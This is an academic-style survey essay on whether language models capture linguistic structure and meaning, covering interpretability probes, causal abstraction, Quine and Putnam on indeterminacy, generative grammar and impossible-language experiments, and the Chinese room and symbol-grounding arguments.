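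A probe's accuracy depends on its own ability to learn a task as well as on the representations it is given. To measure that ability, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In one, each word in the vocabulary is assigned a random part of speech and keeps it throughout the corpus, so "walk" might be an adjective everywhere. Since English contains no such pattern, a probe that predicts these tags must have memorised them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. In tests on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than more complicated probes of similar accuracy.

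The control task also has problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that it is too unlike language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb in English, but a control task gives it the same tag every time, so the best strategy is to memorize each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) obtained the tags by prompting the model and got about 94% of the real tags and 74% of the random ones right. The 20-point gap would make this the least selective method in the study, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A likely reason is that a vector that identifies a word is enough to look up its random tag.

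Another approach is to prefer simple probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) quantifies this preference by counting the bits needed to send the tags to someone who already has the vectors, including the bits that describe the probe. A probe that amounts to a long dictionary takes many bits to describe. The count depends on the code chosen for describing probes, but this choice matters less as the corpus grows, because translating one code into another takes a fixed number of bits.

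Even an excellent probe shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates how little presence may mean. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Analyses that were standard at the time, which didn't correct for the huge number of comparisons, found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The 2025 paper describes running 300 sentences from film reviews through a language network with entirely random weights. A simple probe could still tell favourable from unfavourable reviews better than chance, presumably because even random arithmetic preserves some information about which words went in. The paper recommends also running every such analysis on a randomised copy of the network, a check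 that neuroscientists can't do with a brain.

### Transplanting part of a computation

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change that information and see what happens. Consider a network that sees two pairs of letters and answers "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, so that it should answer "yes" to AA BB and "no" to AB CC. A natural hypothesis is that the network works out whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

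We can test this by running the network on AA BB and recording the part of its internal state that supposedly stores "the first pair matches". We then run it on AB CC and replace that part with the recorded one. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should switch from "no" to "yes". Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such replacements that give the predicted answer. When it is high, researchers say that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that responds to interventions in the same way.

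The relevant part need not be a particular group of artificial neurons. Researchers usually apply a reversible function, called an alignment map, to the whole state, then transplant some of the resulting numbers and convert everything back. In most studies the map is linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any network maps perfectly onto any algorithm that gives the same answers.

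The most important assumption is that different inputs leave the network in different internal states. A powerful enough map can then recover the input from the state, do the algorithm's computation itself, and arrange the numbers to match. Sutter and colleagues trained complicated maps on networks with random weights and got an accuracy above 80%. They also tested the Pythia language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should end with "Mary". They reached 100% accuracy with randomly initialised models, and a perfect fit with the smallest trained ones, which can't do the task.

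One response is to allow only linear maps, which is justified in principle at the last layer. Under the diversity condition, predictions determine the vectors there up to a linear change, so if a linear map can read something in one set of coordinates, a linear map can read it in any other. But the theorem doesn't cover earlier layers, where an encoding could be highly nonlinear because a later layer could undo it. Sutter and colleagues also cite evidence that networks store some information in nonlinear ways. The dilemma in their title is that researchers may miss real mechanisms if they allow only linear maps, but can find whatever they like if they allow any map.

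Their own results suggest a partial solution. As training went on, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score. The existence of a map is uninformative by itself, but it is informative if a trained network needs only a simple map and an untrained copy needs a very complicated one. There is still no agreed way to weigh a map's simplicity against its accuracy.

### Several explanations of one small network

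Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search completely. One of them had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. There are at least two natural ways to do this. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. The other is to check whether only the first is true or only the second is. The intermediate results differ:

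| Inputs | At least one | Both | Only the first | Only the second | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Looking inside the network may not settle which method it uses. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. If we count anything above 0.3 as "true", the neuron computes whether at least one input is 1. If we raise the cutoff to 0.7, it computes whether both are.

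Méloux and colleagues required each interpretation to be consistent with what the rest of the network does, and still found many. Different subsets of the XOR network reproduced its behaviour without error, and a single subset had several interpretations. When they started from candidate algorithms instead, they tested only two and found perfect matches for both, each in more than one place. They call two explanations incompatible if both have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, but differ in the algorithm or its location.

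Some of these conflicts are less serious than they sound, because a network may contain two mechanisms that can each produce the behavior alone. Descriptions of the two don't contradict each other unless one is claimed to be the only mechanism. The Dead Salmons paper calls this overdetermination and suggests that more targeted interventions can help, such as blocking one mechanism to see whether the other takes over. Further interventions are less helpful when the conflict arises because researchers are free to choose an interpretation, as with the neuron and its cutoffs. The remedy then is to restrict in advance what counts as an explanation.

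Researchers can also test whether two networks use the same algorithm without identifying it. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) make variants of each network by altering parts that don't matter for the task. If both networks run the same algorithm, a variant of one should resemble the other network as closely as it resembles its own original. They tested this on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six underlying algorithms sorted the list, and two counted. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks.

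This result is useful because researchers can claim that models share a structure without writing the structure down. But the comparison relies on linear similarity between internal vectors, so it assumes the restriction that Sutter and colleagues question.

### Klein's invariants

The philosopher Colin Klein tries to avoid choosing a map. In *What Do Language Models Model?* (Klein, 2025), he starts from the way programmers define data types, by the operations they allow and what those operations leave unchanged. For example, an item added to a list has a definite position, but an item added to a set does not. We can therefore learn something about the form in which a system holds information by asking which changes leave its processing unaffected.

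In a transformer that predicts the next word, each position draws only on earlier ones. Adding words to the end of a passage therefore leaves the vectors for the earlier words essentially unchanged, which Klein calls substring invariance. In "To fish, you need a rod" and "To fish, you are a giant", the later words decide whether "fish" is a verb or a noun, but they can't alter the vector the network has already computed for it. Klein concludes that transformers hold text in a form with no more structure than a list, whereas people build branching structures. He therefore regards transformers as models of the corpus and poor models of our linguistic capacities.

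He admits that the argument isn't conclusive, because the vectors at later positions could contain the whole structure up to that point. He sees no obvious mechanism for this, but attention seems a plausible one. The vector for "giant" can draw on the vectors for all the earlier words, so it could encode that "fish" was a noun after all. A listener can also reinterpret earlier words without changing what she heard.

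These invariants follow from the design of the network, so a transformer with random weights has them too. They may rule out some accounts of what transformers do, but they can't identify the algorithm a particular model has learned. Picozzi's invariants are more informative here because they depend on what the model predicts.

### One gate, two functions

Some ambiguity remains even when we know exactly what every part does. Take a gate whose output voltage is high only if both input voltages are high. If high means "true", the gate computes "and". If high means "false", its output is false only when both inputs are false, so the same gate computes "or". *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet* (2019) treats this as the standard example of indeterminate computation. *Structuralism, indiscernibility, and physical computation* (2022) compares it to the two square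 roots of −1, i and −i, which can be swapped throughout algebra without changing the structure.

Curtis-Trudel replies that a system has only one computational identity once we fix a scheme for labelling its states. That is true, but something has to fix the scheme. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir appeals to the system's surroundings. He describes cases in which the same gate explains a system's movements when treated as an "or" in one scenario and as an "and" in another. He counts Klein among the philosophers who leave interpretation out of computational theory. If we care only about structure, we can side with them and say that the gate has one structure with two descriptions. But we still have to settle the labels to know what the gate's states mean.

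### Gavagai

The philosopher W. V. Quine raised this question about human speech in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist who has to translate an unknown language without a dictionary or an interpreter. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. The speaker would say "Gavagai" on the same occasions whether the word applied to rabbits, to their parts or to stages in their lives.

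The linguist could point to a rabbit's ear and then its foot and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. To ask this, she must already have translated the word for "same". If she translates it as "belongs to the same animal as", "gavagai" could mean "rabbit part" and the answer would still be "yes". One change in the translation makes up for another, much as shrinking the context vectors made up for stretching the token vectors.

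Quine generalised this into the indeterminacy of translation. Two translation manuals could both fit everything speakers say, or would say in any circumstances, and still give incompatible meanings for the same sentences. He denied that any further fact would make one manual correct. This claim is stronger than ordinary underdetermination, where a fact exists but we lack the evidence for it.

In practice people don't have this trouble. The psychologist Ellen Markman proposed that young children assume a new noun names a whole object, which would rule out rabbit parts. This is a good explanation of why people who share the assumption settle on the same translation. Quine could accept that explanation and still say that the assumption doesn't make the translation right.

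### Swapping the cat and the dog

Hilary Putnam, who had defended scientific realism with the miracle argument, later gave the problem a more mathematical form in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). Suppose the world contains only a cat and a dog, and the dog chases the cat. We can interpret a small language in two ways:

| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
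| "Tom" | the cat | the dog |
| "Rex" | the dog | the cat |
| "is a cat" | true of the cat only | true of the dog only |
| "chases" | holds from the dog to the cat | holds from the cat to the dog |

"Tom is a cat" and "Rex chases Tom" are true on both interpretations. On the swapped one, "Rex" names the cat, "Tom" names the dog, and "chases" holds from the cat to the dog, so "Rex chases Tom" is still true. "Tom chases Rex" is false on both. Every sentence we can build from these words with "not", "and", "every" and "some" also has the same truth value on both interpretations. A complete list of the true sentences therefore does not determine whether "Tom" names the cat or the dog.

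The method works for any number of objects and any way of exchanging them, and it uses the same kind of one-to-one pairing as Newman's objection to Russell. Putnam also showed that we can choose a different exchange for each possible world so that every sentence stays true in exactly the same worlds as before. In his example, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees in the actual world, yet "A cat is on a mat" keeps its truth value in every possible world. So even if language models have captured all of the modal structure, that structure doesn't fix reference either.

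Looking for invariants gives a definite but limited answer here. *Invariance and definability, with and without equality* (Bonnay and Engström, 2013) discusses the idea, which goes back to the logician Alfred Tarski, that logical notions are those left unchanged by every permutation of the objects. Swapping a cat and a dog leaves "everything" and "there are exactly two things" unchanged, but it changes which object "is a cat" applies to.

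Simplicity can't decide between the interpretations in the two-object example, since neither column of the table is simpler. It looks more promising for Putnam's cherries, because the rule that assigns them to "cat" has to mention several special cases. A defender of Putnam can answer that someone who grew up with the strange interpretation would need just as many special cases to describe ours. The philosopher David Lewis held that the two interpretations still differ, because some properties are objectively more natural than others. In his view, words refer to the more natural properties when use alone doesn't settle what they refer to.

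Many philosophers appeal instead to causes, saying that "cat" refers to cats because encounters with cats led people to use the word. Putnam called this "just more theory", because we can reinterpret the word "causes" in "Reference depends on causes" along with every other word. His objection seems to miss the point. On the causal view, the causal relation itself connects the word to cats, however anyone reinterprets the sentence about it.

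### Are people any better off?

Quine and Putnam were writing about people, so if their arguments succeed, human words have no determinate reference either, and lacking it is not a defect peculiar to language models. If the arguments fail, the consequence for models depends on why. Lewis's answer would apply to models as much as to people, since a property is just as natural when a machine uses the word for it. The causal answer favours people, who see and touch cats, over a model trained only on text.

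Anyone who doubts that there is a single correct account of the algorithm a network uses to process a sentence should have the same doubt about a brain. Researchers are better placed to resolve the doubt for a network, because they can copy the network and rerun it on the same sentence with a single number changed, as often as they like.

The ambiguity of reference also matters less for some conclusions than for others. Putnam constructed his exchange to preserve every relation among the sentences. It is therefore a problem for the claim that a model's words are about cats, but not for the claim that the model has captured a structure, provided that claim specifies the relations and counts only what stays the same under a change of coordinates.

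## Generative grammar: structure in the speaker, not in the text

Noam Chomsky and the linguists who follow him use "structure" to mean a system of rules in a speaker's mind that builds sentences as trees of phrases within phrases. They call the study of such systems generative grammar, and many of them think language models provide no evidence about the rules, however well the models write.

### Competence, performance and Merge

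Chomsky calls the system in a speaker's mind an I-language, where the "I" stands for internal, individual and intensional. "Intensional" means that the procedure for building sentences matters as well as the resulting sentences, which are all that a corpus contains. Two people whose rules allowed exactly the same sentences would still have different I-languages if the rules built those sentences differently.

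Chomsky also distinguishes competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge. Performance depends on memory and attention as well as grammar. Applying the rule that produces "The rat the cat bit died" once more gives "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died", which hardly anyone can follow. Generative linguists count it as grammatical and attribute the difficulty to memory. People also say things that their own grammar excludes. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", speakers produce the right verb form only about 85% of the time, according to Futrell and Mahowald.

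In recent versions of the theory, a single operation called Merge builds most of a sentence's structure. It combines two items into one, which can then combine with something else. Merging "the" and "cat" gives {the, cat}, and merging this with "found" gives {found, {the, cat}}. The order inside the brackets doesn't matter, but the grouping does. Three words therefore allow three complete structures, {a, {b, c}}, {b, {a, c}} and {c, {a, b}}, while four words allow 15. The words are put in order only when the speaker has to say them one after another, a step generative linguists call externalisation.

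Merge can also take an item from inside a structure and combine it with the whole structure. In "What did John eat?", the word "what" comes first but refers to the thing eaten. On this theory, "what" occupies both the front of the sentence and the object position after "eat", and we pronounce it only at the front.

### One phrase, two trees

"Old men and women" can describe a group in which only the men are old, or one in which everybody is. The words and their order are the same, but the trees differ:

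- [old men] [and women]
- old [men [and women]]

Two different grammars can generate exactly these four phrases: "men and women", "old men and women", "men and old women" and "old men and old women". In grammar A, "old" always groups with the next noun, while in grammar B it groups with everything that follows. Linguists say that A and B have the same weak generative capacity, because they generate the same strings, but different strong generative capacity, because they assign different structures. English speakers accept both readings of "old men and women", so their grammar must allow both structures. This third grammar generates the same four phrases, so a complete list of them wouldn't be enough to determine which of the three grammars a speaker has.

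Real text gives more help than such a list, because it also contains frequencies and contexts. A writer who mentions "old men and women" may add that all of them are over eighty. In the Language Log post *Latent trees*, the linguist Mark Liberman uses simple counts to infer how words group. In about a billion words of medical text, "sickle cell" occurs 10,561 times and "cell anemia" 2,422 times, which suggests the grouping [sickle cell] anemia. For "rat bile duct", the counts are 203 for "rat bile" and 22,366 for "bile duct", which suggests rat [bile duct]. Both groupings are correct. But the method uses counts to choose between trees after assuming that the text came from a process that respects phrases and that words within a phrase occur together more often.

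### "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously"

In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Both are nonsense, but only the first is grammatical. He assumed that no part of either had ever occurred in English, and argued that any statistical model would therefore rule out both on the same grounds. He concluded that "grammatical" can't mean "statistically likely".

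The argument works against raw counts, which would be zero for both sentences, but not against models that estimate the probability of unseen sequences, for example by grouping words into classes. In 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira trained a simple model of this kind on newspaper text, and it gave the first sentence about 200,000 times the probability of the second.

Chomsky's conclusion has held up better than his argument. Futrell and Mahowald report that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, gives "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times as probable because its words are more common. To isolate grammar, researchers therefore compare sentences that differ in one respect, such as whether "is" or "are" follows "The keys to the cabinet".

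The philosopher Gabe Dupre makes a more general objection in *(What) Can Deep Learning Contribute to Theoretical Linguistics?* (2021). Networks learn from performance, whereas linguistic theories describe competence. People who infer one from the other usually assume that performance is competence plus noise. Dupre finds this assumption unmotivated, because competence and performance could differ to any degree. A perfect predictor of text would give the sentence about the rat, the cat and the dog a tiny probability, but we couldn't tell from that number whether grammar or memory was responsible.

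In its strongest form, the objection would also threaten linguistics, because speakers' judgements about sentences are performance too. Futrell and Mahowald observe that linguists routinely infer competence from such judgements, and think researchers can treat models the same way. Dupre could reply that linguists choose their sentences carefully to separate grammar from other influences, while a network trained on everything people write has to reproduce them all together. That seems a good reason not to infer a grammar from overall success at prediction, but it is a weaker objection to experiments with carefully matched sentences.

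### An algebra of trees

Marcolli, Berwick and Chomsky (2023), in *Syntax-semantics interface*, state the theory in exact mathematical terms. The structures that Merge can build form a free, commutative, non-associative magma. A magma is a set with an operation that combines any two members into a member of the same set. "Commutative" means order doesn't matter, "non-associative" means grouping does, and "free" means no further equations hold.

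A second operation splits a tree into a piece and the remainder. Merge needs this operation to move "what" to the front of a question. Together with an operation that puts trees side by side, it gives a Hopf algebra. Physicists use the same kind of algebra to extract finite answers from calculations in particle theory that would otherwise give infinity. Marcolli and colleagues use it to assign meanings to trees. On their account, the computation takes place in syntax, and semantics needs only a notion of nearness. In their simplest model, each word is a point in a space, and the point for a phrase lies on the shortest path between the points for its two parts. This space could be a space of word embeddings, so the theory allows for embedding geometry in semantics but not in syntax.

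Marcolli and colleagues title their section on transformers "No, they don't", in answer to claims that language models disprove generative linguistics. They start with the tree of a phrase and its head, the word that determines the kind of phrase, such as the verb in a verb phrase. They then look for the word that receives the most attention from the head. If this is reliably the verb's object, for example, they call the relation between verb and object "attention-detectable". They cite experiments that found several such relations in trained networks.

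This shows that transformers are compatible with Merge, but not that they contain it, because the construction takes the tree and its head as given. It also treats the sentence as an unordered set of words and uses networks in which words can attend to later words as well as earlier ones, unlike the networks in today's chatbots.

Still, Marcolli and colleagues, including Chomsky, allow that language models may contain evidence about syntax. They compare the models to particle accelerators, in which physicists look for faint traces of a known process among huge amounts of other data. Recovering syntax from a network's weights would be a hard "inverse problem", but linguists who have a theory of what to look for could use the models as laboratory equipment.

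### The String Statistics Strawman

Other generative linguists allow much less. Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, call the models "useless for linguistics". They compare them to the work of the mathematician Andrei Markov, who in 1913 analysed the sequence of vowels and consonants in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. They add that models need vastly more text than children do, and that children go through stages in which they use structures adults don't. (They also contrast the brain's 20 watts with the 70 megawatts of a computing centre in Memphis, but this concerns efficiency rather than structure.)

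Futrell and Mahowald think that such criticism depends on the String Statistics Strawman, which they set out in four steps:

1. Language is a formal system that generates sentences from structures.
2. Language models, like Markov's, are statistical models trained on strings.
3. Chomsky showed in 1957 that the statistics of strings can't characterise such a system.
4. So language models don't model language in this sense.

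They can make this reply without rejecting the first premise. The second is true of how the models are trained, but the comparison with Markov is misleading. A simple Markov model predicts the next item using only a fixed number of preceding ones. A system can also assign probabilities to strings while building each one as a tree of nested structures. For example, a program could apply the two rules for balanced parentheses, opening a new pair with a probability of 0.4 and stopping with a probability of 0.6 each time both are possible. It would produce "()" with a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144, and would never produce ")(".

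The third premise is true if "statistics" means counts of strings. It is false if "statistics" covers everything a learner could infer from strings, because a learner can infer a system of rules that isn't stated in terms of strings. The fourth statement doesn't follow, because it needs the second meaning. Futrell and Mahowald conclude that Bolhuis and colleagues could be right about human language and about how models are trained, and still be wrong about what the models have learned.

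This reply establishes only that trained networks could contain something like a tree.

### Signs of trees in models

To turn "The man who is tall is happy" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" and get "Is the man who is tall happy?" A rule that moved the first "is" would give "Is the man who tall is happy?" Both rules give the same result for shorter sentences such as "The man is happy". In 2018, McCoy and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both rules, and the networks learned the rule based on word order. Futrell and Mahowald report that when Ahuja and colleagues used the same examples with a more realistic training objective, their networks learned the rule based on structure. As in Ahuja and colleagues' experiment on verb agreement, part of the preference for structure came from how the networks learned.

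Researchers have also used probes to reconstruct trees from models' internal vectors, but a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024), in *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation in both Humans and Large Language Models*, looked for trees in behaviour instead. They told people and ChatGPT that a man called John has a special way of speaking, and that for "She had an idea" he says "she had". They then asked what he would say for "We put some orders together".

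The example fits many rules, such as leaving out the last two words. But people and ChatGPT tended to leave out a constituent, meaning a complete phrase in the tree. Shortening "We put some orders together" to "We put together" removes the constituent "some orders", while shortening it to "We put some" removes "orders together", which isn't a constituent. On a set of matched English sentences, people removed a constituent 93% of the time and ChatGPT 87%. In Chinese, people did so 97% of the time but ChatGPT only 43%, which was still above chance. A small network given only the properties and positions of words did little better than chance after one example, and needed about 50 to catch up in the main English test.

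Liu and colleagues varied the example to get many different deletions from the same sentence, then looked for the tree that best explained them. Suppose that in 1,000 tests people remove "the cat" from "John found the cat" 530 times, "found the cat" 440 times and "John found" 30 times. The tree John [found [the cat]] accounts for 970 of the deletions, while [John found] [the cat] accounts for only 560. The best trees accounted for about 80% of the actual deletions, for both people and ChatGPT. The procedure always produces a tree, so the evidence is that the share of deletions the trees explained and their similarity to the trees linguists draw were both well above chance.

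*Nature Human Behaviour* published a version of the study with 372 participants in September 2025. A reader commenting on Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring* (2025) objected that the words of a constituent also tend to occur together and make sense together, so ChatGPT might simply remove whatever looks most like a unit, without representing a whole tree. Two results count against the simplest version of this explanation. ChatGPT still favoured constituents in sentences that were grammatical but meaningless, and its choice of constituent varied with the language. For example, given an English sentence containing "for the future", people and ChatGPT tended to remove the whole phrase, but in comparable Chinese sentences they more often removed only the noun phrase inside it. A more sophisticated statistical explanation could still be right, but it would have to include something close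 to phrases and their types.

The computational linguist Tom McCoy suggests that models may succeed because they have learned the kinds of formal structure that generative linguists describe. Futrell and Mahowald welcome this as a hypothesis. They say it would be a striking victory for generative grammar if a learner with few built-in assumptions arrived at the linguists' own structures. But they don't count the models' success alone as a victory for it, because the models come from the rival tradition of learning from distribution. The evidence so far supports trees of some kind, but many theories of grammar use trees, so it doesn't establish Merge in particular.

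### Impossible languages

Chomsky's best-known objection to language models is that they learn possible and impossible human languages equally easily. He made this argument about programs like ChatGPT in a 2023 *New York Times* essay with Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull. In all known languages, he argues, rules depend on phrases and not on counting words. No language forms the negative by putting "not" after the third word, although the rule is simple. Generative linguists explain this by an innate universal grammar, which limits the languages that children can acquire. If language models learn both kinds of language equally easily, we can learn nothing about what makes English a human language from the fact that they learn it.

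Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested the claim by altering English text and training small GPT-2 models on the results. They trained each model five times from different starting points. There were three groups of impossible languages:

- Shuffles: the tokens of each sentence appear in random order, in an order fixed by the sentence's length, or in an order rearranged within short windows.
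- Reversals: all of the sentence, or the part after a random marker, runs backwards.
- Counting: a marker for singular or plural comes four tokens or four words after the verb. In the comparison language it comes directly after the verb.

The main measure was perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that a model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Random shuffles were the hardest to learn, followed by fixed shuffles of whole sentences and then shuffles within windows. The unaltered language had the lowest perplexity in every group, but the gaps were much smaller for reversals than for shuffles, and minimal for counting.

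Kallini and colleagues therefore examined the counting languages more closely. The models predicted the marker better when it came directly after the verb, though they also learned to predict it in its unnatural positions. To see how, the researchers replaced parts of a model's internal state for a singular subject with the corresponding parts for a plural one. In all three languages, the information about grammatical number stayed at the subject for about three layers, then moved to the position just before the marker. The models thus used the same mechanism for the unnatural rule as for the natural one, but took longer to learn the unnatural rule.

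They attribute the preference for English to information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to be close together. This is a bias towards a property of human language other than phrase structure. The linguist Tim Hunter objects that the study doesn't compare impossible languages with ones based on constituents. A marker directly after the verb is easier to predict than one four words later, even for a learner with no knowledge of phrases.

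### Is the difference real?

In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) argue that the languages models found hard in these experiments were either random or more complex than English, and that models learned several others almost as easily as English. Futrell and Mahowald, who co-authored the 2024 study, reply that every altered language was harder to learn than English. These claims are compatible, because some of the altered languages could be only slightly harder.

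Bowers and Mitchell are right that random shuffles destroy information that no learner could recover. But anyone who knows the rule can undo a fixed shuffle or a reversal, so for an ideal predictor each altered sentence is exactly as predictable as the English original. Suppose that one in 1,000 two-word phrases is "green ideas". Reading forwards, "green" might come first in one phrase in 50 and "ideas" follow it one time in 20. Reading backwards, "ideas" might come first in one phrase in 10 and "green" follow it one time in 100. Both products are 1/1,000. A fixed order for sentences of 20 tokens also takes only about 61 bits to describe. When networks find such a language much harder to learn than English, the difficulty therefore comes mostly from the networks' bias.

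Whether they find such languages harder depends on the experiment. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, trained GPT-2 models on nine languages, from Danish to Hebrew, and on six altered versions of each. The models learned the natural version better in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. They learned natural text better than text with neighbouring words swapped in eight of the nine languages, but better than fully reversed text in only two. Ziv and colleagues admit that their choice of tokens and training settings could have affected the result, though they argue that a good test of learning biases shouldn't be so sensitive to these choices. Their count also weights small and large differences equally.

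Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, also used several languages and found that models had some human-like biases but did not fully align with people. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), GPT-2's prediction error was 0.83 on natural language and 1.81 on reversed language, a far larger gap than Kallini and colleagues found. But each figure comes from a single training run. Reversing text also leaves it equally predictable in principle, so such a large gap may have more to do with the particular set-up.

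Another problem with reversal as a test is that Merge builds trees without left-to-right order, so a sentence read backwards can have the same tree. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that full reversal doesn't directly conflict with hierarchical structure, and classify it as impossible because it violates other principles, such as those on what pronouns can refer to. Learning reversed English is therefore weak evidence that a network ignores phrases. Partial reversals and counting rules are better tests because they cut across phrases.

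There is also no agreed list of impossible languages. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, call Kallini and colleagues' ranking of these languages arbitrary because it isn't based on how many linguistic rules each one breaks. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, propose starting with clear cases of possible and impossible languages and modifying the networks until they separate the two better. For example, weakening a transformer's nearly perfect memory for earlier words might strengthen its preference for locality and make it more like a human learner.

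### What people do with impossible rules

The argument has less human evidence behind it than it appears to, since nobody can ethically raise a child on an impossible language. Musso, Moro and colleagues (2003), in *Broca's Area and the Language Instinct*, taught German speakers some real rules of Italian or Japanese, along with invented rules that violate universal grammar, such as one that puts the negative after the third word. Brain scans during learning showed that activity in Broca's area, a region involved in grammar, increased over time only for the real rules.

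But the participants did learn the invented rules. Futrell and Mahowald point out that in the Italian experiment, they learned them about as accurately and as quickly as the real ones. Generative linguists can reply that the participants treated the invented rules as a puzzle and used general intelligence instead of their language faculty, which would explain the scans. But if so, accuracy doesn't distinguish possible from impossible languages in adults, and it is unfair to demand that it do so in networks. It would be fairer to compare mechanisms, and Kallini and colleagues found that networks used the same mechanism for both kinds of rule.

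### Consequences for the argument from success

Chemla and Nefdt (2024), in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, argue that models are bound to learn some languages that people never would. Even if networks do learn counting languages as easily as English, part of the argument from success would hold, because their success with English would still show that English has patterns that extend to new sentences. The altered languages have regularities too, and networks do badly when a random shuffle removes the regularities of word order.

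It would not show that those patterns are phrases. If a network would succeed whether or not a language's rules depended on phrases, we can't tell from its success which kind of language it has learned, just as epicycles could fit a planet's path whatever caused it. To find out, we need to test how the network handles unfamiliar sentences, such as questions containing two verbs, or examine what happens inside it.

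Learning a counting rule also wouldn't show that a network lacks phrase structure when it processes English. The German speakers who learned to put a negative after the third word still knew German grammar.

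## Understanding: the argument that form alone cannot give meaning

Many critics would deny that a language model understands any English, even if researchers found the complete grammar inside it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, about half of whom agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

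The word "understand" makes the dispute harder to follow because it covers several questions. One is whether a learner can work out from text what words mean. Another is whether a model's words refer to things in the world, as "Paris" refers to a city. A third is whether a model has any conscious grasp of what it writes. The answers may differ. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) drops the word "understanding" to avoid verbal disputes.

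### Searle's room and Harnad's dictionary

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room with a set of English rules for answering strings of Chinese characters with other strings. People outside pass in a story and questions about it, both in Chinese. Searle follows the rules and passes back answers that seem to come from a fluent speaker, although he knows no Chinese. Since he does everything a computer does when it runs a program, he concluded that running a program can't by itself produce understanding.

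The usual objection is that Searle is only one part of a larger system. Nunes and Antunes (2024), in *Machines of Meaning*, imagine that the rules describe a simulated Chinese speaker in every causal detail. The man who works through them is then only one part of the simulation, so his ignorance of Chinese is little evidence about whether the simulated speaker understands it. Searle replied to such objections that he could memorise the rules and leave the room, making him the whole system, and still not understand Chinese. He also thought that simulating understanding doesn't produce understanding, just as simulating a storm doesn't produce weather. Nunes and Antunes answer that an artificial heart isn't a simulated heart, because it really pumps blood. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like a storm or more like pumping blood, and the thought experiment doesn't settle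 it.

Searle's argument applies to a program written by hand as much as to a trained network. He thought it also applied to systems that take in more than text, such as robots, since the images from a robot's camera could reach him as more symbols to process by rule.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a narrower problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He asked how anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more entries. The symbols mean something to people who read Chinese, but this meaning is "parasitic" on the meanings in the readers' heads. Grounding is the connection between a symbol and the thing in the world it refers to. The problem is how a system's symbols could have this connection without an outside interpreter.

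Harnad answers that a learner has to ground some words directly, by trying to sort things into kinds and finding out which attempts were right. The learner can then learn other words from descriptions. A child who has learned "horse" and "stripes" directly can learn "zebra" from the phrase "a horse with stripes". Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, adds that the problem arises only for content words such as "cat", and not for words such as "if", which have a use but don't refer to anything. Helen Keller couldn't see or hear, but she grounded enough words through her other senses to learn the rest through language.

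Harnad treats conscious understanding as separate from grounding. It feels like something to understand "The cat is on the mat", and he thinks GPT-4 lacks both this feeling and grounding. A robot that could do everything people do with words and objects would have grounded words, but we still couldn't explain how or why it felt anything. He also disagrees with Searle about robots. Searle could carry out a chatbot's program himself, but he couldn't become a robot by running its program, because seeing and grasping aren't just computation.

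### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied their version of the argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one islander in place of the other.

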